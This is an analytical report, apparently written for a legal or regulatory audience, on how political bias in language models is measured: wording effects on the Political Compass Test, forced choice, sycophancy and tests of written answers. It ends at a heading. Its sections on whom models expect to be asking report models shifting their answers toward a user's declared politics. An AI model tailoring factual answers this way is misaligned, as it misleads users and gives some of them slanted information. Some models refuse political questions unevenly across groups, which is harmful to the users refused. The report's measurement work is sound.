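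Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so the test looks perfectly repeatable, but scores can still change with the wording. Debevc and colleagues found that, for the larger models, total variation stayed roughly flat as they lowered the temperature, because variation within each prompt fell while variation between prompts rose. Röttger and colleagues worked at temperature zero, so their experiments may show somewhat larger wording effects than an ordinary user would encounter.

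Language was one of the most influential factors, often shifting the score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The instruction, the answer labels and the order of the options also noticeably affected the score. Reducing the model's numerical precision, which developers do to save memory, generally had the least effect.

Even a half-point shift on a 20-point scale can decide a case. The second-largest Gemma model, with an average economic score of −2.73, would pass under the illustrative limit of −3 but fail if its score shifted 0.5 points to the left.

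Debevc and colleagues also compared multiple choice with a chat format, in which the model first writes an answer in its own words and then picks the option that matches it. In the chat format with step-by-step reasoning, the Qwen models scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than in multiple choice, but this comparison rests on only 12 matching configurations per model. Without the reasoning step, the shifts were smaller and could be zero.

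On economic questions, these results are the opposite of those of Röttger and colleagues, whose models moved right when they wrote freely. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes the direction of the forced-choice effect as disputed. It cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without the fixed options, and another in which results stayed fairly consistent between formats. So a court could not correct a forced-choice score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

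### How a model that ignores the questions can look neutral

A model that guesses at random averages out at the centre of the compass, because each scored proposition has two answers on each side of its axis and their points cancel out. A model that always picks the first option also averages out at the centre, but only because Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of the runs, so that formatting habits would not look like political opinions. Without the reversal, that model would always answer "strongly disagree" and land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. It would stay at zero on the economic axis, where agreement counts as left-wing on half of the propositions and right-wing on the other half.

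The smallest Gemma model appears to have scored near the centre on both axes regardless of the propositions' content. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" almost 80 percent of the time, but its strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out. Its answers pointed toward the libertarian left on exactly half of the propositions, as would be expected by chance. The largest Gemma model's answers pointed left on 71 percent of economic propositions.

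Debevc and colleagues check the individual answers as well as the coordinates. A regulator who looked only at the coordinates might wrongly conclude that the smallest model was the most neutral and reward its developer. Always agreeing, by contrast, can push a model well away from the centre on the social axis, where agreement points the same way on 31 of the 43 propositions.

A developer could also move a score toward the centre without changing which side the model takes. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to act as a centrist, the share of extreme answers on economic propositions fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 percent. The model mostly gave milder versions of the same answers, which a test that adds up points would show as a large reduction in slant.

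Missing answers can also affect scores. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of Swiss politics, replaced unreadable answers with the midpoint of the scale. It left out models with too many gaps and checked that other replacement values gave the same overall result. Without these precautions, using the midpoint could make a model that often declines to answer look moderate.

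### The case for the questionnaires

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that the size of the lean varies but its direction usually stays the same. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B scored on the libertarian left under every paraphrase. Most of the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested also scored on the libertarian left.

David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that models lean the same way from one test to another. According to Barmettler, Rozado's research from 2023 to 2025 found a left lean across 15 political tests, 24 models and four ways of measuring. If these scores were only noise, some of the tests should have put the models on the right.

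Scores may also differ much more between models than between wordings. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variance in scores and the phrasing explained less than 2 percent. These percentages depend on which models the researchers include, because wording explains a smaller share of the variance when the models differ widely. Still, they suggest that a tester can often tell which of two models leans further left, even without knowing exactly how far either one leans.

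Survey researchers have known since at least the 1970s that wording affects people's answers too, although Kamal and colleagues write that humans do not change their responses when a question is framed differently. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge the effect in humans and say that the effects in language models are much more extreme. Pollsters manage the problem by keeping their wording fixed and tracking how answers change over time, and a regulator could do the same. The comparison is limited, though, because a poll usually describes a large group and does not lead to fines.

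Averaging scores across many configurations is probably the best technical answer. If scores vary between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single test will often be off by that much. The average of 300 independent tests has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √300, or about 0.09 points. Debevc and colleagues show that this amount of testing is practical.

But averaging gives a precise answer only for the mixture of prompts the tester chose. In the design used by Debevc and colleagues, Slovenian counts as much as English, which would make little sense for a product that Americans use almost entirely in English. Averaging also cannot remove an effect all the prompts share. If every prompt forces the model to choose an answer, averaging over 300 of them gives a very precise estimate, but only of how the model answers when forced to choose.

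Forced choice also makes large studies easier to run. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues collected more than 260 million answers to see how 200,000 fictional personas changed the scores of seven models. They say that open-ended answers would have made a study of this size impractical, and they cite Rozado's finding on direction as a reason to trust forced choice.

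This argument is good for research but weaker for enforcement, because a regulator investigating one product does not need 260 million answers. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, the multiple-choice tests took about 40 hours of processor time and the chat tests took about 672, even though the chat tests covered only English. But 672 hours is reasonable if a company's contract or a fine depends on the result.

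### When the direction changes too

Barmettler tested whether the left lean persists when models vote on actual referendums instead of answering general policy questions. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare their views with candidates' views. He also asked nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vote in 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. He gave them the official information that voters had received and asked for a yes or no.

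One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to vote 98 percent of the time in the main version of the test, so Barmettler compared the other eight. On the questionnaire, they agreed most with left-wing parties, and generally agreed less with parties further to the right. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with parties in the centre or centre-right. They were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

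The size of this change is uncertain. The questionnaire had four possible answers and the referendums had two, and Barmettler accepts that this could account for part of the difference. Some of the models may also have learned the results of past referendums from their training text. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9 percent of the time, which political judgment alone is unlikely to explain. But even if a model had only memorized the results, its votes would still show that a left lean on a questionnaire need not carry over to a different task.

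The choice of questions can also make a model appear to lean left or right. xAI's Grok 4.20 voted no on 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote, and on 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative vote. Barmettler interprets this as a dislike of change. If he had used only the progressive proposals, Grok would have looked strongly conservative.

Language also mattered, but much more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four national languages 98 percent of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50 percent of the time. A regulator would therefore need to measure stability separately for each product.

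### Answers that nobody forced

A more basic objection is that forcing a model to answer might itself create the lean. Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, makes this argument in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave the model 84 openings to complete, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Most were about politics, history or science, and a few about everyday subjects such as cooking steak. Before post-training, the model often argued for one side when completing the political ones, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. After post-training, it produced balanced text every time.

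Tam argues that a forced-choice test cannot distinguish a model that favours liberal policies from one whose default answers happen to match liberal positions when it has to choose. Agreement between different tests does not fully answer this objection, because tests that all force a choice could share the same flaw.

The study is limited by its use of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Tam also did not give the model the PCT, so she did not compare forced and unforced answers to the same questions. She thinks the partisan patterns inside the model survive post-training and could reappear in its answers, for instance when it infers a user's politics.

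Some evidence suggests that current models sometimes take sides even when they could stay neutral. Alali and colleagues found that models took a side in almost every case, and GPT-5 did so on all 24 issues when they asked it directly. But many of their questions nearly forced a choice. In some, they asked which of two countries was justified and listed both in brackets.

Barmettler's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that at least one leading model often refuses even when the prompt demands an answer. Nobody appears to have published an unforced run of the PCT on the leading models of 2026. Such a run would be inexpensive and would show whether the high rates of invalid answers in 2024 still apply. Tests that grade written answers to more ordinary questions can also avoid forcing a choice, but they depend on a grader's judgment.

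### What a stable direction can prove

If an accuser tests a model with hundreds of wordings of a questionnaire and it scores on the left in nearly all of them, the accuser has good evidence that the model leans left on that questionnaire. This could be enough to establish the first premise if the rule requires only that the model show some lean on such a test.

Most rules would also need to consider the size of the score. A model that scores −0.2 under every wording leans the same way each time, but hardly anyone would expect its developer to spend much money correcting it. A duty that requires reasonable effort has to distinguish that model from one that scores −6.

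The size does not need to be exact. If a model averages −6 and never scores above −4.5 under any reasonable wording, it is safely below a limit of −3. If it averages −2.73, the test cannot show which side of the limit it is on, and a regulator should not claim that it can. A rule could account for this uncertainty by requiring the whole plausible range of scores to fall beyond the limit.

The developer faces the same problem when it claims to have fixed a slant. If it reports that its model's economic score improved from −3.2 to −1.5, it might have retrained the model or changed one verb in the test. GPT-3.5's score moved by that much with no change to the model. The developer would need to run the same prompts before and after the change and report how often the model gave no valid answer each time. It should also publish the individual answers, since the average could improve if the model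 had started to answer at random.

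## Whether the score depends on who seems to be asking

A benchmark can produce the same score on every run and still mislead if the model gives different people different answers. The second premise requires the score to reflect the answers users receive, and users differ from testers. Some mention their politics or use products that keep information about them from earlier conversations.

This sycophancy resembles what survey researchers call the interviewer effect, in which people answer some questions differently depending on who asks. Törnberg and Schimmel cite a 1988 study of how the interviewer's race affected what black Americans said about racial issues in election surveys. They measured the effect in language models by changing the interviewer and keeping the questions the same.

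### The experiment

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the PCT, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. They first asked every question without an introduction. They then repeated the PCT, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, varying what the asker said about themselves. In one condition, they introduced each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". In another, the asker was a progressive Democrat. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

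For the survey questions, they measured how far a model's answers were from those of real Democrats and real Republicans. Suppose a question has four options in order, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". The distance between two sets of answers is the least movement that would turn one into the other, counting both the share of answers moved and the number of steps each share travels. Dividing by the largest possible movement puts the result between 0 and 1:

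d(M, P) = [ |F_M(1) − F_P(1)| + … + |F_M(K−1) − F_P(K−1)| ] ÷ (K − 1)

Here K is the number of options, F_M(k) is the share of the model's answers that fall within the first k options, and F_P(k) is the same share for the party's supporters.

In an invented example, Democrats split 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent across the four options, and Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. If the model answers "favour", its distance is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.23, from the Democrats and (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.40 from the Republicans, so the item counts as closer to Democrats. If the model answers "oppose" instead, the item counts as closer to Republicans. So the share of items closer to each party can change a lot when individual answers move by only one step.

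### How far the answers moved

Without an introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, they were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of items. When the asker was a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. Five of the six models also crossed to the right of centre on the PCT, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre.

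The progressive introduction had much less effect. It raised the share of items closer to Democrats to between 85 and 93 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved about eight times as far right for the conservative as left for the progressive.

That ratio is unstable because it divides an average rightward shift of 0.081 by an average leftward shift of only 0.010. Averaging four runs of the main conditions gave a leftward shift of 0.000, so the ratio could not be calculated. Counted in items, the rightward shift was about three times the leftward one. All six models showed the asymmetry, so its direction is more certain than its size.

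### Whom the models expect to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that models treat a question with no introduction as coming from someone who wants a left-leaning answer. For the 30 most partisan survey questions, they asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear, and then asked for its own answer. With no introduction, the models picked the option most typical of Democrats as the one the asker wanted 75 percent of the time. That share rose to 87 percent when the asker was introduced as a progressive and fell to 19 percent when the asker was introduced as a conservative.

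These reports are weak evidence about what causes the lean. A model's account of its own reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. The lean might also shape the model's guess about what the asker wants to hear, rather than result from that guess.

Their other probes do not fully fit the theory. Asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94 percent of their descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But they placed this person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

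Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the share of items closer to Democrats by no more than five points in any model. This rules out the possibility that every introduction pushes models to the right. It also fits the idea that models already answer as if a researcher were asking, but the result would be the same if they did not adjust their answers for askers with no stated politics.

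A more informative check presented the asker as a retiree, a student or an "ordinary American". If models leaned left mainly because they responded as if an academic were asking, the retiree should have moved their answers a long way. On the same 30 questions, the retiree moved answers 0.032 further from Democrats, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican.

Törnberg and Schimmel call the left lean under default prompts real, and they do not claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they think is hard even to define. Their experiment therefore does not refute the claim that a model leans left for people who reveal nothing about their politics, but it does refute the claim that the score from default prompts also describes what declared conservatives receive.

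### Why the shift is larger to the right

A model that already gives the most left-leaning answer to most questions has little room to move further left, which could explain the asymmetry. In support of this, Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and least far left for the progressive one. They argue that a model with a fixed ideology would instead have resisted moving right for the conservative.

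Some of this correlation is arithmetic. If every model ends up in a similar place when a conservative asks, the models that started further left must have moved further. Six models are also very few for a correlation. A ceiling does not explain why the models start near it. The asymmetry would look the same whether they absorbed a left lean from training text or were accommodating an imagined left-leaning asker.

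*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of starting position when system prompts gave seven models political personas. On scales of 0 to 100, the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. The left-wing persona still brought them closer to its extreme, because most had started on the left. Starting position explains less on the social scale, where the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one and brought them closer to its extreme.

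In this experiment the persona explained about 88 percent of the variation in economic scores, and the choice of model less than 3 percent. The choice of model explained over 90 percent in the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, but that study varied the wording and kept the persona fixed, as Bućan and colleagues point out. They also concede that their own 88 percent is high partly because they designed the personas to cover the whole political range.

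*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, September 2026) found the opposite asymmetry when it put short user biographies before survey questions on topics such as abortion and climate policy. Six of the eight models analysed shifted their answers more for a liberal user than for a conservative one. GPT-6 Luna's answers, for example, moved 0.51 points on a five-point scale for the liberal user and 0.17 for the conservative.

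However, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured these shifts against a user described as ideologically neutral, not one who had said nothing. Both studies could be right if models treat a silent user as more liberal than one described as neutral. The studies also used different questions, models and countries, so comparing them cannot settle the matter. A regulator should be wary of any claim that models accommodate one side more than the other unless it specifies the baseline.

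### Identity and opinion

The words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" are also ambiguous, because a model could take them as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. The best evidence that it does not explain all of it is that the models also moved right, though less far, when the user was introduced as a researcher from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That introduction gives an employer and a purpose but does not ask for a conservative answer.

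In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues tested the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion separately. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy. Some prompts described the user's political group, some argued for one side in the first person, and some did both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, graded each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

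All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the user's group, even when the user expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to group identity tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). The score of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, differed by 15.8 points between users with right-leaning and left-leaning identities. When users only stated an opinion, Kimi shifted away from it. Testing only with opinions would therefore miss most of Kimi's sycophancy, while testing only with identities would understate Llama 3.3 70B's.

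Kimi's reaction to opinions also shows why a tester should record the direction of each change. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, distinguishes four possible results when only the user's nationality changes: the answer becomes more favourable to the user's country, becomes less favourable to it, changes without favouring either side, or stays the same. Only a shift toward the user's country counts as sycophancy.

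The shifts found by Fu and colleagues may be larger than those in ordinary use. Their group descriptions gave details such as religion, news sources and support for Donald Trump, and the prompt told the model that it was writing for this user. The graders' scores also agreed only moderately with human ratings when identity and opinion appeared together. Still, the study used written comments, which shows that the effect can occur outside multiple-choice questionnaires.

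Users can also reveal their politics through vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question the same. In multiple-choice tests, this switched the side that GPT-6 Luna supported in 20.9 percent of pairs and the side that Claude Haiku 5.5 supported in at most 0.9 percent. The loaded terms carry assumptions, so some of these changes may be reactions to the claim in the question rather than to the person asking.

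### Which user the duty protects

If a model's slant depends on the user, a rule against slant has to specify which users it protects: the anonymous user, who reveals nothing; the typical user, represented by an average across all users; or each user separately.

Suppose a regulator considers a model's lean too large if it is more than 3 points from the centre on a scale from −10 to +10. A model averages −4 for strangers, −5 for declared progressives and +4 for declared conservatives. Assume also that the developer knew this and could easily have corrected it, so the only open question is whether the lean counts as too large.

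If the duty protects the anonymous user, the developer is in breach because a score of −4 is beyond the limit, even though other people receive conservative-leaning answers.

If the duty protects the typical user, the result depends on who uses the product. With 80 percent strangers, 10 percent declared progressives and 10 percent declared conservatives, the average is −3.3, a breach. With 50 percent strangers, 20 percent progressives and 30 percent conservatives, the average is −1.8, which is not a breach even though every user receives answers beyond the limit. The regulator could prevent this by averaging the size of each lean and ignoring its direction. The second mix of users would then average 4.2, a breach.

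If the duty protects each user, the developer is in breach toward all three groups. A developer would also be in breach if its model were neutral with users who don't introduce themselves but leaned 4 points toward whichever side a user declares, even though that model would pass a test with no introductions.

| Whom the duty protects | Model that leans left for strangers and right for declared conservatives | Model that is neutral for strangers and leans toward declared partisans |
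|---|---|---|
| The anonymous user | Breach | No breach |
| The typical user, by simple average | Depends on the mix of users | No breach if the two sides are equally common |
| Each user | Breach | Breach |

None of the American rules and proposals described earlier makes clear which of these readings applies. The typical user is a sensible choice for federal purchases, because an agency knows roughly who will use its chatbot and for what. A company that advertises an unbiased product promises that to every customer, which favours protecting each user. The anonymous user is the easiest to test, but the usual questionnaire is a doubtful substitute for a real stranger's questions, since models tend to detect that it is research and a stranger would ask in their own words.

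An average also requires knowing how often real users reveal their politics to a chatbot. None of these experiments measured that, and outsiders lack the data. The developer may have it, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for it.

Protecting each user does not require a separate test for every person. A tester could run the same questions with no introduction and with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral askers, then report every result. The askers could be described by their opinions as well as their identities. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker in this way. The cues should not all be extreme, because in six of the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested, the most conservative group produced a smaller rightward shift than a more moderate conservative group.

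The tester should also count refusals. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 25.5 percent of questions from conservative users and 16.2 percent from liberal ones. An average of only the answers it gave would not show that difference.

### Whether fitting answers to the user is a remedy

A developer might argue, with some merit, that a model that gives conservatives conservative answers has corrected its slant. Bućan and colleagues say a model's ability to work from different values may be desirable, since it lets people across the political spectrum use the same product. A conservative who asks for help with a campaign speech does not want a neutral one. The executive order on federal purchases also exempts partisan judgments that the user asks for.

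But a user can mention their politics without asking for a partisan answer. Someone who says they are conservative and asks whether a tariff will raise prices presumably wants to know whether it will. If the model changes its answer because of their politics, it has added a slant they did not request.

The model may also be fitting its answer to a stereotype. When Fu and colleagues described a user as a committed conservative arguing for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 still moved 6.9 points to the right. Slant based on identity can be hard to notice. The graders flagged one-sided treatment in 30 percent of comments when the model knew only the user's identity, 38 percent when it knew only the user's opinion, and 18 percent when it knew neither.

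Tailoring answers to users who declare their politics also doesn't help a conservative who never mentions politics and gets the left-leaning default. Removing sycophancy alone would not correct the slant either. If a model leans left by default and right for declared conservatives, training it to ignore what users say about themselves may give those conservatives the same left-leaning answers as everyone else.

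A developer therefore has to correct the default lean and also limit how far the user's politics can move it. One instruction may not do both. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona through the system prompt. The persona changed the models' political positions but explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far users could move them. A developer that adds a neutrality prompt and retests only with anonymous questions could report success while users who state their political allegiance still receive slanted answers.

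## Whether tests of written answers are better evidence

Varying the asker makes a questionnaire more informative, but most users never see a questionnaire answer. They ask for an explanation, advice or a draft essay, and the reply may run to several paragraphs. Such a reply can lean in ways that a choice between "agree" and "disagree" cannot, by leaving out an argument, giving one side the better evidence, or recommending one side's policy in the last sentence.

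A model's lean on a questionnaire may therefore be larger or smaller than its lean in ordinary replies, as the PCT experiment with writing tasks suggested. Academics, a newspaper and two AI companies have tried to get closer to ordinary use by scoring written answers. Their tests are better evidence for the second premise than the PCT, but each depends on somebody's judgment of what counts as slanted.

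### Slant as readers perceive it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall left that judgment to ordinary readers. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and the researchers added some that the raters had suggested. The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, so dislike of Elon Musk, for example, could not lower Grok's ratings. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations.

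On 18 of the 30 questions, the raters perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Raters' politics may affect how much slant they perceive, and Republicans did perceive more than Democrats. But Democrats also placed most of the models on the left. They had little reason to complain about answers that favoured their own side, so partisan grievance cannot explain the whole result. A regulator using this method should report the two parties' ratings separately, because a combined average depends on how many raters it recruits from each party.

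A bipartisan panel can still be wrong about the facts. Hall accepts that readers may find a false statement neutral and a true one slanted. He and his colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values, so their results provide little evidence about factual questions.

Surveys of this size are also too expensive to run regularly, Hall told Harrison, and companies update their models often. He suggested surveying small groups and training a model to predict their ratings, but said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. That is a reason to be cautious about the other tests, most of which use a model as the grader.

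### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six chatbots with questions that, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, researchers had designed to gauge responses to hot-button issues. The Post sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent. The figure was 50 percent for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

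These percentages fit a list of 30 questions, so one answer moves a model's score by 3.3 points. Claude and Grok, for example, differ by one answer.

The share of left-only answers also doesn't show how a model answers the rest of the time. According to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased* (2026), Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in 33 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Subtracting right-only answers from left-only answers gives a left lean of 43 points for Claude and 7 for Grok. Counting all one-sided answers gives 73 percent for Grok and 43 percent for Claude. Grok therefore looks much better than Claude on the first measure and much worse on the second. The first measure fits a rule about a model's overall lean, while the second fits a rule that protects each user from one-sided answers.

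The format is a more serious problem. The Post told the models to use no more than 30 words and write at a ninth-grade level. Two sides of an argument barely fit into 30 words, so the limit could push a model toward picking one, much as a forced choice does. Gemini still gave balanced answers almost every time, so the limit did not make balance impossible.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how much the format mattered by rerunning the test on two of the models and removing the Post's conditions one after another.

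| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the Post's original conditions, the author got results close to the published ones, so the drop comes from the changes to the test. Oddly, the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the differences were within the margin of error. The author guesses that the word "essay" prompts a model to argue for one side.

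For the last row of the table, the author kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. There is a good case for removing some of the others, such as a question about using the military to conquer new territory, because most Republicans would also say no. As The Decoder notes, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and it scored better under the Post's method for doing so. But the filter appears to have cut the list from 30 questions to 19, and the dropped questions held most of GPT-5.5's remaining left-only answers. A developer could therefore cite the 15.8 percent and an accuser the 34 percent for the same model.

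Removing the Post's instructions also doesn't recreate ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt. The replication shows that the Post's figure depends heavily on the format the Post used, but it doesn't establish what the figure would be in ordinary use.

The author also had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers by stricter criteria. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and rated 67.4 percent at least somewhat left of centre overall, though only 10.5 percent were solidly left. They rated 81.1 percent of Claude's answers even-handed. So the replication casts doubt on the size of the Post's result for GPT-5.5 but supports its direction. That support is more persuasive because the author plainly wanted to rebut the Post and worries that Trump could use its figures to pressure AI companies.

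### Tests that developers run on themselves

For its 2025 test, OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one refers to an invasion. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model graded each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

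The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports scores about 30 percent lower for GPT-5. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions pulled them further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. Varying the slant of the questions is useful to a regulator because it measures how a model responds to a user's politics as well as its default lean.

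OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses show signs of political bias. Of the tests discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring what users receive. However, "all responses" includes recipes and computer code. In the conversations that Röttger's team collected for the IssueBench test described below, about 1.8 percent of opening prompts passed their filters for political relevance. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, OpenAI's upper limit would be about 0.55 percent of political responses, which is still low but 55 times the published figure. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's estimate without access to the conversations.

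MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objects that the five faults OpenAI's grader checks for miss obvious bias. It points to questions such as which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. These examples are not conclusive, because a reply that blamed one party could arguably fall under one of the five faults, as personal opinion or lopsided coverage. But a developer that defines the faults decides what its grader checks for.

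OpenAI, for instance, left out replies that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could create a slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI that did consider sources. Researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and the answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were slanted.

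Anthropic's testers instead asked each model for help with both sides of an issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy, and compared the two replies. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, the pair fails. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the prompts include requests for essays, stories, analysis and jokes.

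In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses between "Response A is better", "Response B is better" and a verdict that the two are similarly helpful. A pair of responses counts as even-handed if the grader gives the third option a probability above 50 percent, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

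These scores don't show which side a model favours. Suppose two models each fail 11 pairs in 100. One writes the better reply for the left in all 11, while the other favours the left in six and the right in five. Both score 89 percent, but only the first has a systematic lean. OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1 has the same limitation. To prove slant with Anthropic's test, an accuser would have to count how often each side got the better reply. This is possible because Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions.

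Releasing the questions also partly addresses the complaint that a developer can choose ones its own model handles well, because outsiders can rerun the test, add topics or change the weights. But any developer can train a model on a published set. The settings also need checking, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that included instructions on political balance but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. This difference could partly explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5, although Gemini got the top score without those instructions.

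### Prompts taken from real conversations

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 1.77 million opening prompts that people had sent to chatbots and kept only English requests for help with writing about political issues. Four annotators then replaced the issue in each request with a blank and cut other details specific to that issue, as well as any wording that favoured a side. They left the rest unchanged, including spelling mistakes. This produced 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by the blank.

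The researchers filled the blanks with 212 issues that also came from real prompts. Each issue appeared in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The full set has 2.49 million prompts, and they used 636,000 of them to test eight models in late 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also graded every reply, including its own, as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against or a refusal.

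Each model took one stance in at least half of its replies on at least 70 percent of the neutrally worded issues. Sometimes that stance was neutral, as in GPT-4o-mini's replies about the ethics of abortion, or one nearly everyone would share, as with domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, an issue that divides Americans.

Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, using the voters' answers to matching questions on the website iSideWith. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, so +1 means unanimous support and −1 unanimous opposition. On the death penalty, Democrats scored −0.04, almost evenly split, while the largest models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues.

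In the tests with positive and negative wording, most models usually took the side the user requested, but they often added a caveat from the other side. The more positively GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request. So a user who wants an essay against gender-inclusive language could get a weaker one than a user who wants an essay in favour, and a questionnaire would miss that difference.

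IssueBench is more realistic than the other published sets, but its templates omit the political leanings of the original requests. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue filled the blank. This keeps users' leanings from affecting the measurement, but real users often signal their views. The conversations also came from several older collections, whose users may differ from today's. Each issue counts equally in the overall results, however rarely people ask about it.

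### Errors by the graders

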